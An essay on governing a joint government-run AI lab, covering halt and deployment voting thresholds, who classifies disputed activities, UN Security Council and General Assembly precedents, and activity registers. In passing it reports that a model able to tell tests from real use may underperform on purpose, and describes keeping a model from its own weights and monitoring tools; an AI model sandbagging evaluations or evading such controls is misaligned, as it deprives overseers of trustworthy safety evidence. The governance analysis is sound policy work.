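# Who decides whether a disputed activity falls under the halt vote or the deployment vote in a joint AI lab

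## The two votes and the activities that fall between them

A joint AI lab develops frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) under a treaty between the governments that own and oversee it. The governments vote in a council, often with weights based on what each has paid in. Designs for such labs usually make it easy to stop work and hard to put a model to use. In the simplest version, a small share of the votes can stop a piece of work (the halt vote), but it takes a large share to put a model into use (the deployment vote) or to lift a halt (the resumption vote). A simple majority or the lab's managers make all other, ordinary decisions.

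Many of a lab's activities don't clearly fit any of these categories. Suppose the lab has trained a model, has not released it, and wants it to plan and run the lab's own experiments. The managers will call this research because nobody outside the lab gets access. A member government that dislikes the idea will call it a deployment because the model is working on real machines, with the permissions it needs to do so. The number of votes the plan needs depends on which label is correct. Someone therefore has to classify the plan, and that classification can decide the outcome before anyone votes on whether the work is a good idea.

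Governments have begun to build something close to a joint lab. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research lab with more than a billion euros in initial funding, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Private partners including AMD and Schwarz Digits have pledged 800 million euros of seed money over five years, and the participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of GPU time a year. The lab is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. As recently as February, what looks like the same plan under an earlier name had no settled funding, location or leadership, according to Bertuzzi's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will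 focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (2026).

EFAI fits the definition above only loosely. It is a public-private venture, and its legal vehicle, a consortium under EU law, still needs approval. Piotr Sankowski of the Polish research institute IDEAS sits on its advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Whoever ends up voting on its work may face the classification problem early, because the founders want open science, and publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is nearly irreversible. In September, 21 countries and the Commission separately called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, which would mean supervising developers rather than running one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

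### Why stopping is the easier vote

The case for unequal thresholds is that some mistakes are harder to undo than others. If the council wrongly stops a training run, the lab loses time and money, but the engineers can resume from the half-trained model saved on disk. A wrong decision to release a model may be impossible to correct, because nobody can recall the weights once outsiders have copies.

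Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests a voting rule based on this in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. The paper considers a project run by the US government alone to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive work), overseen by a board of technical experts. The board could use simple majorities for lower-risk, reversible decisions and supermajorities for consequential decisions that may be irreversible.

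Hastings-Woodhouse would let even junior technical staff stop a training run, partly because nobody has ruled out a model that improves itself drastically within hours. The same paper stresses how weak the evidence for safety can be, because a model that can tell a test from real use may underperform on purpose. Both concerns place the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, and a high voting threshold is one way to impose it.

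Governments also distrust one another. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes data-centre kill switches that the leadership of every founding member could use. The stated worry is that the United States might seize the data centres once AGI exists. A member might therefore use a switch because it distrusts a partner, even if it has no complaint about the model.

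Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that an insider could sabotage the project by feigning a safety concern, and offers a weaker variant in which staff file requests to pause and a compliance team answers quickly. Forethought lists bureaucracy as one drawback of an international project compared with a purely American one, because it could make the project fall behind competitors.

A halt can be reversed only if the vote to lift it passes. Hastings-Woodhouse places resuming training after a pause among the decisions that could need a supermajority. If that means two thirds, slightly more than a third of the votes can make a temporary halt permanent. The lab could technically restart the work after a mistaken halt, but the council may not have the votes to allow it. Members who want the work to continue therefore have good reason to dispute whether something counts as a halt.

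### Three proposals and their numbers

Each of the three proposals below lets a few people stop an activity that needs many people's approval, but none uses a halt vote in the pure form described above.

Forethought, a research organisation, bases its proposal on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Eight other founding members would share 15% of the equity: the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). These include "when to deploy a model", when to release its weights, which company does the development, and what limits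 apply to the document that sets the model's values.

The main proposal gives the founding members a separate say, but the draft treaty attached to it does not. Voting power follows equity, and companies may buy equity but get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% on offer to later investors, and their equity dropped out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could approve a deployment by itself. With the founders' condition, it would still need five partners.

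The proposal provides kill switches for stopping the machines, with no vote required. Restarting is not on the list of major decisions, so on a plain reading the American majority could order the machines back on. The specifics are tentative. Forethought describes most of the work in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) as closer to work in progress than to its usual publications, and as part of a line of research it does not currently plan to pursue.

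Hastings-Woodhouse's plan involves a single government and so has no council of members, but the paper is the most explicit of the three about what happens inside the lab. At a series of checkpoints, the technical teams must make a safety case (a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe in a given setting). The board must approve each step by a supermajority, though the paper doesn't specify its size. The suggested checkpoints come before pre-training, between pre-training and post-training, before internal deployment, and whenever the model is to be given access to more systems, data or computing power.

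Stopping is far quicker. A worried staff member goes to one designated contact, who carries out the pause. A written justification might follow within an hour, and the board and a senior official would hear of a credible threat within several hours after that. The president can also order an immediate halt. If lower levels cannot settle the concern, the board decides whether to resume work or extend the pause.

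The third text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It sets out a treaty to limit AI development and does not include a lab. The treaty pairs an executive council, at first only the United States and China, with a technical body. The council acts by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

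The agreement sets its limits by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, so here too a single refusal blocks the run. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body can pause training until it judges the run safe.

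### Who decides what a deployment is

Forethought's proposal includes an expert committee, but its only job is to decide, if necessary, when the project has reached AGI. No one is assigned to decide whether a given act is a deployment. Someone must also judge what else counts as a major decision, because the draft treaty introduces its list of them with the word "include". The draft leaves "all other decisions" to a simple majority, which the United States holds. The United States could therefore decide what belongs on the list, unless that ruling is itself a major decision.

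The proposal's aims support both a narrow and a broad reading of "deployment". In the series overview, the core idea is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and leave the daily running to the United States, which favours a narrow reading. But Forethought also wants to keep any one country from controlling superintelligence, and to leave room to slow down during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research. Such an explosion would happen largely through internal use. If internal use is an ordinary decision, the other founders have no effective vote at the stage Forethought most wants to restrain.

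Hastings-Woodhouse explicitly names internal deployment, which avoids that gap, but does not say who would sort the cases. The board would need a way to judge whether an activity is "lower-risk" or "potentially irreversible" before it knew which majority applied. Permission checkpoints raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Giving a model one more database gives it access to more data, and a lab might do that several times a day.

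Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to judge only technical safety and leave strategic uses of AI to other parts of government, but admits that no clear line separates the two. The paper's example is a model that forecasts world events for the government. The board can assess how prone the model is to hallucinate misleading predictions, but how an adversary would react to American forecasting ability is a strategic question.

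Scher and colleagues at MIRI come closest to saying who decides. In their draft agreement, a technical body proposes changes to definitions and can exempt activities, subject to vetoes by council members. The parties also commit to a dispute resolution process. But the draft relies mostly on numerical caps, which the researchers argue in their commentary prevent disputes over how each side interprets qualitative language.

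The argument works well for training, where inspectors can count operations, but poorly for deployment, which has no comparable quantity. Even for training, numerical limits don't settle every dispute about labels. The limit for further training of models that predate the agreement is 10²³ operations, a tenth of the limit for a new model. A run of 5 × 10²³ operations is therefore illegal if it counts as further training of an old model, but permissible, with both inspectors' signatures, if it counts as training a new one. A developer that rebuilds an old model heavily enough will want to call it new.

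### Two meanings of "deploy"

"Deployment" does not yet have a settled meaning that drafters could borrow. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, defines it narrowly. A developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access given to a third party mainly to help develop or evaluate the model does not count. A separate provision requires large developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

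In California, using an unreleased model to run the lab's experiments counts as internal use, not deployment, however much of the research the model does. Under the checkpoints that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, the same use is an internal deployment and needs prior approval from a supermajority of the board.

Both definitions are defensible. SB 53 is about disclosure, and it can define "deploy" narrowly because other provisions cover internal use. A drafter who copied the definition into a joint lab's treaty without those provisions would make internal use an ordinary decision, even though no one had chosen that result. The third-party test also works poorly when governments own the lab, a case California's legislators had no need to settle. If a member's defence ministry asks for access to the model, it could be a third party or an owner using its own property.

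If the threshold is high because deployment is irreversible, the wider meaning of deployment, which includes internal use, is the better one. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that thieves could steal the weights of a model in internal use, staff could misuse it, and it could speed up research beyond what people can follow. A thirtyfold speed-up in development could require thirty times as many hours of human review, or more. Switching the model off ends the use but does not undo what the lab has already learned or built with it. Still, requiring a supermajority for every internal use would nearly stop a lab's work, and the paper sensibly allows approval for some purposes and not for others. But each time a purpose shifts, people can dispute whether the approval still covers it.

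### Three questions and an example lab

Disputes about which rule applies come in three forms, and a procedure that handles one may do nothing for the others.

The most obvious question is whether an activity is a deployment or an ordinary decision. It comes up before the work starts, or soon after somebody notices that the work has started.

Another question is whether a halt already in force covers the activity. Scher and colleagues let their technical body pause "a training run or class of training runs", and someone will eventually ask what belongs to the class. If the council has halted a model's training, the lab may also need to know whether it can keep using the copy it saved the week before.

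The remaining question is whether a motion counts as a halt motion. A proposal to suspend a project clearly does, but a proposal to cut its computing budget by 90%, or to hold it until an audit is finished, might have the same effect without being called a halt.

A hypothetical lab illustrates how much each answer matters. It has six members and 100 votes: A has 40, B has 20, C has 15, D and E have 10 each, and F has 5. A halt takes 34 votes, an ordinary decision 51, and a deployment or a resumption 67. The United States has a majority in Forethought's plan, but no member has one here, so even an ordinary decision needs votes from at least two members. A can halt any activity alone, and no deployment can pass without A because the other five members have only 60 votes. But A and D together have 50 votes, one short of what an ordinary decision takes.

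Suppose the lab's managers propose using the unreleased model for experiments. A, D, E and F, with 65 votes between them, are in favour, and B and C, with 35, are against. Nobody changes sides.

| Question | The work goes on if | The work stops if |
|---|---|---|
| Is the activity a deployment or an ordinary decision? | It is ordinary: 65 votes, 51 needed | It is a deployment: 65 votes, 67 needed |
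| Does a halt in force cover it? | It does not: no resumption vote needed | It does: 65 votes to resume, 67 needed |
| Is the opponents' motion a halt motion? | It is an ordinary motion: 35 votes, 51 needed | It is a halt motion: 35 votes, 34 needed |

A halt takes 34 votes and a deployment takes 67. If 34 votes are against a deployment, at most 66 can be for it, so any group that can halt work can also block a release. One could object that the classification therefore hardly matters, because if B and C lose the argument over whether the experiments are a deployment, they can still move to halt them.

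Sometimes that will be right. But a halt comes after the work has begun, which is too late for a release of weights and may be too late for a fast-moving research programme. B and C must also find out about the work, and the lab's managers can make ordinary decisions without bringing them to the council. A can also dispute what kind of motion it is. If B moves to suspend the model's access to the computing cluster pending a review, A can answer that this is an instruction to management about the use of equipment. If A's description prevails, the motion needs 51 votes, and B and C have 35.

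## How the vote on classification can undo the vote it classifies for

If A and B cannot agree on whether B's motion is a halt, the obvious solution is a council vote. If the treaty sets no threshold for that vote, the council will probably treat it as an ordinary decision, which takes a simple majority. Any group with 51 votes could then avoid the 67-vote rule for deployments by first voting that its plan is not a deployment.

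### The effective threshold

Suppose the treaty treats a disputed activity as a deployment until the council votes to call it ordinary. Let *q* be the votes an ordinary decision takes, *D* the larger number a deployment takes, and *c* the number it takes to call the activity ordinary. (The italic letters are thresholds. Plain C and D are still members of the lab.)

Members who want the activity to go ahead have two routes. They can accept that it is a deployment and win the deployment vote, which takes *D*. Or they can vote to call it ordinary, which takes *c*, and then approve it as an ordinary decision, which takes *q*. The same members can vote both times, so relabelling takes the larger of *c* and *q*, not their sum. Supporters will pick whichever route needs fewer votes, so the smallest share that can get the activity done is:

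effective threshold = min(*D*, max(*c*, *q*))

In the example lab, *q* is 51 and *D* is 67. Members A, D, E and F, with 65 votes between them, want to use the unreleased model for experiments.

| Votes needed to call the plan ordinary (*c*) | Effective threshold | Can 65 votes approve the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 51 | Yes |
| 51 | 51 | Yes |
| 60 | 60 | Yes |
| 67 | 67 | No |
| 80 | 67 | No |

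If *c* is 51, the 67-vote rule protects nobody, at least for activities that someone can plausibly call ordinary. The rule holds only if *c* is at least 67. Raising *c* above 67 adds no protection, because supporters with 67 votes can win the deployment vote anyway.

A *c* below 51 is harmless only if the council makes ordinary decisions. If the lab's managers can make them alone, and they favor the plan, *q* drops out of the formula. A *c* of 34 would then let the managers and a third of the council put a model into use.

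A halt is just as easy to undo. Suppose B and C use their 35 votes to halt all work with the model. Lifting the halt takes 67 votes, which their opponents don't have. But if a simple majority can decide that a particular activity falls outside the halt, A, D, E and F can exempt the experiments, then the fine-tuning, then the next training run, until the halt is still formally in force but no longer covers any work that anyone wanted to do.

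In a council with 100 votes, 34 are enough to block a decision that needs 67, but it takes 50 to block one that needs 51. Allowing exemptions by simple majority therefore raises the number of votes needed to keep work stopped from 34 to 50. Opponents of the work can also lose earlier, in the vote on classification. If 51 votes are needed to classify a motion as a halt motion, then calling a halt takes 51 votes in practice, even if the treaty requires only 34.

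### Defaults, abstentions and honest votes

Until the council decides, a disputed activity can be treated as a deployment (a strict default) or as ordinary (a permissive default). If every member votes yes or no, this choice matters less than negotiators might think, because the voting threshold can make the two defaults equivalent. Under a strict default that 67 of 100 votes can overturn, the activity becomes ordinary if at least 67 votes favour that. Under a permissive default that 34 votes can overturn, it stays ordinary unless at least 34 votes oppose that, so it again needs at least 67 in favour. In general, a strict default that a share *c* can overturn is equivalent to a permissive one that any share above 1 − *c* can overturn.

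The two defaults are no longer equivalent when members abstain or are absent. Suppose A, D and E (60 votes) call the experiments ordinary, B (20) calls them a deployment, and C and F (20 together) abstain. Under the strict default, the experiments count as a deployment because 60 votes are too few to classify them as ordinary. Under the permissive default, they count as ordinary because B's 20 votes are too few to classify them as a deployment. Each abstention or absence therefore favors whichever default the drafters chose.

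Drafters could restore the equivalence by counting only the votes cast. The supporters then have 75% and B has 25%, and the experiments are ordinary under either default. However, poor attendance then reduces the number of votes needed. If only A, B and D attend, A and D can lift the strict default with 50 votes out of 70, although the drafters may have thought they were requiring 67.

The formula also assumes that members vote on the label as they would vote on the activity, but some won't. A government may like the plan and still think it is a deployment, or may fear that its rivals will later use a loose definition against it. Honest votes like these can raise or lower the number of votes an activity actually needs. Suppose *c* is 67 and only A, D and F, with 55 votes, support the experiments. If C opposes the experiments but concedes that they are ordinary, that label passes with 70 votes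 and the experiments go ahead with the support of only 55.

### Forethought's shares

Under Forethought's plan, the United States has 52% of the votes, and a deployment needs two thirds. If a simple majority decides what counts as a major decision, then a simple majority is effectively enough for deployment too. The United States could put any model to use without other members' support by voting that the use was not a deployment.

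If *c* is two thirds, the number of partners the United States needs, if any, depends on who owns the rest of the equity. Forethought reserves 10% for countries in good standing, meaning those that agree to stop training frontier models, and offers 23% to later buyers. If governments held and voted all the equity, the United States and the eight other founders, who share 15%, would have 67%, only a third of a percentage point above the threshold.

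Equity held by companies carries no votes, so the more they buy, the larger the American share of the votes becomes. If 78 or fewer points of equity carry votes, the 52 American points make up at least two thirds of the total. The founders and the countries in good standing account for 77 points. Other governments would have to buy more than one of the 23 points on offer to stop the United States from deciding both the classification and the deployment alone. The draft treaty doesn't make clear whether the 10% carries votes. If it doesn't, they would have to buy more than 11 points.

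The classification vote needs every safeguard that reclassifying an activity could remove. For example, the main proposal's requirement that six of the nine founders agree would help only if it also applied to the classification vote. Otherwise the United States could reclassify a deployment without the founders' consent and then approve it by simple majority.

### The Security Council's double veto

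The founders of the United Nations saw this problem in 1945. The Security Council then had eleven members, five of them permanent: China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any seven members could decide a procedural matter. Any other decision needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so each of the five had a veto. Because the veto applied only to non-procedural matters, someone had to decide which matters were procedural.

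The four governments that sponsored the founding conference in San Francisco answered in a joint statement, which France also accepted. *Article 27*, a chapter of the UN's official digest of its own practice, reproduces the text. The four governments thought an important dispute of this kind was unlikely. If one arose, the Council would need seven votes, including those of the permanent members, to call a matter procedural. A permanent member could therefore block a matter from being called procedural and then veto the resolution, which became known as the double veto. In the notation above, *c* equals *D*.

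An important dispute arose about a year later, and by 1950 the Council had voted on five of them.

| Date | Proposal | Votes on calling it procedural (for, against, abstaining) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1946 | Keep the situation in Spain on the Council's list | 8, 2, 1 | Permanent members blocked the label |
| August 1946 | Postpone a vote on admitting Albania and Mongolia | 5, 4, 2 | The label fell short of seven votes |
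| September 1947 | Ask the General Assembly to take up incidents on Greece's border | 8, 2, 1 | A permanent member blocked the label |
| May 1948 | Appoint a subcommittee to hear evidence on Czechoslovakia | 8, 2, 1 | A permanent member blocked the label |
| September 1950 | Invite the People's Republic of China to a debate on Taiwan | 9, 1, 1 | The president declared the label carried over a permanent member's objection |

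In each of the three blocked cases, nine of the eleven members voted for the resolution itself, either before or after the block. If *c* had been seven votes with no veto, all three would have passed.

The Soviet Union, usually outnumbered in the Council, gained most from the rule. Rudzinski (1951), in *The So-Called Double Veto*, counts four successful double vetoes, all Soviet, including the August 1946 vote. The United Nations record supports a count of three, because the proposed classification in that vote received only five votes and would have failed without any veto.

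Some members voted differently on whether a resolution was procedural than they had on the resolution itself. According to Rudzinski, France supported the resolution on Spain but voted that it was not procedural, while Poland opposed the resolution and abstained on whether it was procedural. In 1950 two permanent members voted against inviting the People's Republic, but only one of them voted against calling the invitation procedural. If the other had also insisted on the double veto, two permanent members would have had to be overruled instead of one.

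The order of voting affects how easily members can act on such calculations. In 1947 the Soviet president of the Council wanted to settle the label first, so that members would know what majority a resolution needed before they voted on it. Eight members overruled him. Others argued that the Council need not settle the label until a resolution had seven votes and a permanent member had voted against it. But by then every member knows which label would pass the resolution and which would defeat it. The Council voted on the resolution first in three of the five cases and on the label first in the other two.

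### How the president's ruling changed the threshold

The president of the Council, a post that rotates among its members, announces the result of each vote. Under rule 30 of the Council's procedure, a president's ruling on a point of order stands unless the Council overrules it, which in practice took seven votes. A ruling that a matter was procedural could therefore survive if just five of the eleven members did not vote to overrule it, but a proposal to call the same matter procedural needed seven votes and no veto.

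The outcome of the August 1946 dispute depended on how the question was put. The Security Council's Polish president first ruled that postponing the vote on Albania and Mongolia was procedural, then asked who agreed. Five members did and four did not, and he concluded that the motion was not procedural. Some members objected that he had asked the wrong question. If he had asked who wished to overrule him, four votes would not have been enough, and his ruling would have stood.

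In May 1948 the Council's French president ruled that the double veto had worked, and four elected members challenged him. Six members voted to overrule him, two voted against, and three, all permanent members, abstained. Six was a majority of the Council, but overruling him required seven votes, so the ruling stood. The abstentions kept the default in place, as they did in the example lab.

Two years later a British president used the same power to defeat a double veto. China's seat still belonged to the Nationalist government in Taiwan, whose representative voted against treating the invitation to Beijing as procedural. The president ruled that it was procedural anyway. The Chinese representative said this exceeded the president's powers and offered to put the question to the International Court of Justice. The president took that as a formal challenge and asked who wished to overrule him.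 According to the United Nations record, nobody voted for or against, and nobody abstained, so the ruling stood.

The fullest argument came in September 1959, after Laos had asked the UN for help. France, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a subcommittee of Argentina, Italy, Japan and Tunisia to examine statements, conduct inquiries and report back. The Soviet representative, Arkady Sobolev, demanded a vote first on whether the resolution was procedural. Ten members voted that it was, with only the Soviet Union opposed. The Security Council's president, Egidio Ortona of Italy, ruled that the resolution was procedural because the Charter's article on subsidiary bodies appears under the heading "Procedure".

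The UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records, Fourteenth Year, 848th Meeting* (1959) records the full debate. Pierson Dixon, for the United Kingdom, said his government still accepted the San Francisco statement of 1945, but he thought the double veto applied only where there was genuine doubt about whether a matter was procedural, and that the Charter left no doubt in this case. Sobolev replied that the subcommittee would be investigating, whatever its sponsors called it, and that the San Francisco statement had made investigations subject to veto. He also cited the Czechoslovak case, in which the Council had treated a similar subcommittee as a substantive matter.

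Dixon's test stops a permanent member from vetoing the choice of a meeting room by calling it a matter of substance, but somebody has to decide whether the doubt is genuine. If the majority decides that, it controls the classification again, and the veto protects a minority only when the majority agrees that it should. The doubt in 1959 seems clearly genuine, since both sides could cite passages in the same statement and the Council had accepted the Soviet reading eleven years before. The man who ruled on it also represented one of the four countries due to sit on the subcommittee.

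A later instalment of the United Nations' *Article 27* notes that no member asked for a vote on Ortona's ruling, and the subcommittee went ahead. The Soviet representative considered the resolution illegal and not binding, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. A year later, the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly on the Congo despite a permanent member's negative vote. In 1947, a single permanent member had been able to stop the Council from referring the Greek question to the Assembly.

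Sievers and Daws (2015) write in *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* that no double-veto case has occurred since 1948, but they also describe the 1959 Laos dispute. The two are consistent because the last *successful* double veto in the official records was in May 1948. Permanent members tried again in 1950 and 1959, but the president ruled against them both times. Sievers and Daws conclude that the 1959 ruling leaves it uncertain whether the double veto is still valid.

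The UN's founders set *c* equal to *D*, as the formula recommends, and the protection still failed. The rule as written favored outnumbered permanent members, but the advantage passed to the majority once a friendly president could announce that the rule did not apply. A joint lab that requires 67 votes to call an activity ordinary would have the same weakness if its chair could rule on the label and overturning that ruling took a large vote.

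### The General Assembly and China's seat

Reclassifying a question is much easier in the UN General Assembly. Each member has one vote, and abstentions don't count. Important questions need two thirds of the votes cast, and other questions need a simple majority. The Charter lists some important questions, and the Assembly can add further categories by simple majority. UN lawyers took a broad view of this power in a legal opinion on where to hold a meeting. They treated the choice of venue as an ordinary matter unless the Assembly decided by simple majority that it needed two thirds.

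At least one other treaty body has combined the two thresholds this way. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental agreements, a legal adviser explained to a committee that it needed a two-thirds majority to decide questions of substance, but would decide by simple majority which questions those were.

After 1949 the Nationalist government kept China's seat in the General Assembly, although the Communist government in Beijing controlled the mainland. In December 1961 the Assembly resolved that any proposal to change China's representation was an "important question", so seating Beijing would require a two-thirds majority. It reaffirmed this every year from 1965 to 1970. The 1969 vote was 71 to 48 with 4 abstentions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Representation in the United Nations*.

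In 1970 the two-thirds rule blocked a proposal in the UN General Assembly to seat Beijing and expel the Nationalists. The proposal won 51 votes to 49, with 25 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Article 23*, but it needed 67 of the 100 votes cast. The Assembly reaffirmed the rule at the same session. If the proposal's supporters had all voted against the rule, its opponents had all voted for it, and the abstainers had abstained again, the rule would have lost 49 to 51. Some governments evidently wanted Beijing seated, or didn't mind it, but weren't ready to drop the higher threshold.

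By the next year enough of them were. The United Nations' *Article 3* gives the sequence of votes on 25 October 1971:

| Motion | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote first on whether removing the Nationalists needs two thirds | 61 | 53 | 15 | Passed |
| Require two thirds | 55 | 59 | 15 | Failed |
| Vote separately on the words expelling the Nationalists | 51 | 61 | 16 | Failed |
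| Seat Beijing and expel the Nationalists | 76 | 35 | 17 | Passed |

The United States and its allies wanted to keep the Nationalists in the Assembly. They won the vote on the order of business, but then lost by four votes on whether the motion to remove the Nationalists needed a two-thirds majority. The Nationalist representative called that result a flagrant violation of the Charter's rules on expelling members and announced that his delegation would take no further part in the proceedings. He regarded the motion as an expulsion, which needed two thirds whatever the Assembly had just decided, rather than a decision about which government represented an existing member, which did not.

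The final motion won 76 of the 111 votes cast, more than two thirds, so it would have passed under either rule. The choice of rule may still have affected the vote. Fifty-five delegations had voted to require two thirds, but only 35 voted against the final motion, and some may have switched or abstained because the result was no longer in doubt.

The Nationalists and their allies gained from the two-thirds rule until 1970, and Beijing and its supporters gained when it fell. With *c* and *q* both at a simple majority, the effective threshold for seating Beijing was a simple majority throughout. The rule still held up a narrow majority for about eleven months, which is more than the formula would predict, because members took time to decide to use the power they had. A minority in a joint lab might value that delay, but it could not rely on the rule for anything more. A bloc with 51 votes for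 a deployment could use the same votes to remove the 67-vote requirement whenever it chose.

According to the United Nations record, one delegate in the 1970 debate argued for a narrower reading of the Charter, under which a simple majority could add whole categories to the list of important questions but could not raise the threshold for an individual question. The 1961 resolution comes close to breaking that rule, since "any proposal to change the representation of China" is a category with one dispute in it. The distinction would still be useful in a lab's treaty, because members who classify a type of activity in advance don't yet know which proposals the label will help or hurt, so they have less reason to choose a label to get a particular result.

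## Registers of declared activities

A register classifies a joint lab's types of activity in advance and lists the rule that governs each one. When managers want to use an unreleased model for experiments, they look for an entry that covers the plan. If they find one, the council doesn't have to argue about whether the experiments are a deployment.

A register of declared activities works only if members who disagree about a plan can still agree on whether an entry covers it, which depends mostly on how the lab writes its entries.

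### What an entry should contain

An entry needs to identify the model, the purpose, the users, the model's permissions, the computing power, the duration and the governing rule. The lab's managers could describe the same experiments well or badly:

| Item | An entry that can settle a dispute | An entry that can't |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One saved version, identified by a hash (a fingerprint computed from the file), with no further training | "Current and future models" |
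| Purpose | Design and run experiments on filtering training data, using test models of at most 1 billion parameters | "Internal research and related purposes" |
| Users | Twelve named members of one research team | "Authorised staff" |
| Permissions | Read the team's code and logs, and start jobs on one isolated part of the cluster. No internet, and no access to its own weights or to monitoring tools. A person approves any job above 50 GPU-hours | "Access as required, with appropriate safeguards" |
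| Compute | 20,000 GPU-hours in total, including the jobs the model starts | "As needed" |
| Duration | 1 March to 29 May | "Until further notice" |
| Governing rule | Ordinary decision, within these limits only | "Ordinary decision" |

Member B can oppose the experiments and still accept that the first entry covers them, because an engineer can check the hash, the user list and the job logs against the text. If the managers rely on the second entry to let the model help train its successor, and an official on loan from A's defence ministry starts using the model too, A can argue that this is research by authorised staff and B can deny it, because the wording supports either reading. The council still has to decide which label applies, and A can now claim that B agreed to it in advance.

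The UN ran into the same problem in 1948, when a committee tried to work out which Security Council decisions were procedural and therefore free of the veto. According to the UN General Assembly's *Reports of the Interim Committee of the General Assembly* (1948), the committee considered 98 possible decisions and left seven unclassified because their descriptions were too broad. One of the seven was checking whether countries had complied with provisional measures, such as a ceasefire. The committee thought this was procedural if the Council only asked for information, but not if it sent a commission to investigate on the spot, so splitting the entry into those two cases would have settled the matter.

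### Filing, accepting and changing entries

The team that will do the work has to write the first draft of the entry, because nobody else knows exactly what the model needs. The technical body can then check that the entry is complete and matches the actual set-up.

Accepting an entry that makes an activity ordinary is itself a classification vote, so in the example lab it should take 67 votes. To avoid the tedium of voting on every routine entry, the council could let an entry take effect after two weeks unless members with 34 votes object. As with any permissive default, a government that misses the notice would then count as a supporter. *Article IV* of a draft treaty related to MIRI's, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly lets a training run that needs approval go ahead if the international agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend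 the deadline as often as it likes by giving notice, and governments can appeal against excessive delays. Approval by silence seems acceptable for renewing an unchanged entry, but riskier for one that gives a model new permissions.

Entries should also expire, partly because compute limits become looser over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continues, a fixed limit will allow training after a year that would have needed three times as much compute at the start. After 90 days the factor is only about 1.3. Their draft agreement requires governments to update their registers of large AI chip clusters every 90 days, and a similar period would suit a lab's entries. The trend is an average, however, and a single advance can have a larger effect. By one estimate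 they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

Before an entry expires, the lab should have to file a new one if it does any of the following:

- trains the model further or replaces it
- gives the model access to new systems or data, or removes a human approval
- lets in users from outside the named group
- exceeds the compute limit
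- uses the model for a different purpose

Other changes are too small to justify the paperwork. Scher and colleagues propose that the technical body approve a set of small modifications before a training run starts, and that the developer report each one when making it. A joint lab could treat bug fixes and staff replacements within a team the same way. It would also need to add up the compute of similar entries, or managers could split one large project into ten small ones. The MIRI draft has a comparable rule against splitting up chip clusters to keep them below the size that governments must declare.

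The UN committee also had to decide what each entry covered. It reasoned that if a decision is procedural, the steps needed to reach it or carry it out must be procedural too, because vetoing those steps would block the decision. By the same logic, an entry for experiments should cover loading the model onto the cluster.

The committee said the Security Council could create a subsidiary body by procedural vote, but the permanent members would have to agree to its terms of reference if it received powers that the Council itself could use only subject to the veto. A joint lab could adopt almost the same rule. Setting up an automated research system would be an ordinary decision unless the system received permission to do something that would need a deployment vote. This limit would prevent managers from delegating to a model actions they have no authority to take themselves.

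### Permitted and restricted lists

A register can list what the lab may do by ordinary decision, or it can list what needs a deployment vote. The difference matters most for an activity that nobody thought to list. If the register lists permitted activities, the lab has to wait until the council adds the activity, whereas a register of restricted activities lets the managers go ahead until the council adds it.

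Suppose the managers want the unreleased model to negotiate with the lab's chip suppliers, and no list mentions this. A, D, E and F, with 65 votes, are in favour, and B and C, with 35, are opposed. If the register lists permitted activities and a new entry takes 67 votes, the supporters can't add it. If the register lists restricted activities, B and C can block the negotiations if the treaty lets 34 votes add a restriction, but not if it requires 51. A lab that keeps both lists still needs a rule for activities on neither, such as a presumption that they need the deployment vote.

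MIRI's draft includes a whitelist of permitted AI methods, maintained by the technical body. Any training run above 10²² operations may use only methods on the list, and inspectors must check the training code against it before the run begins. However, the draft's definition of these methods excludes any that leave the model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. A lab could therefore use thousands of copies of a finished model for its research without violating the whitelist. Copying the whitelist into a joint lab's treaty would not settle whether such work is a deployment.

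Both draft treaties also allow carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the agency's head considers safe. A carve-out can permit a training run above the general limit of 10²⁴ operations, so developers would have a strong incentive to fit their work into one. A developer might describe training a dangerous model as a way to evaluate the dangers of such models.

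In the MIRI draft, the technical body grants carve-outs and any council member can veto them, while *Article IV* requires a two-thirds council vote. On a council of two, these rules offer nearly the same protection, because a two-thirds vote requires both members. On a council of three with equal votes, two members could approve a carve-out under the two-thirds rule despite the third's objection.

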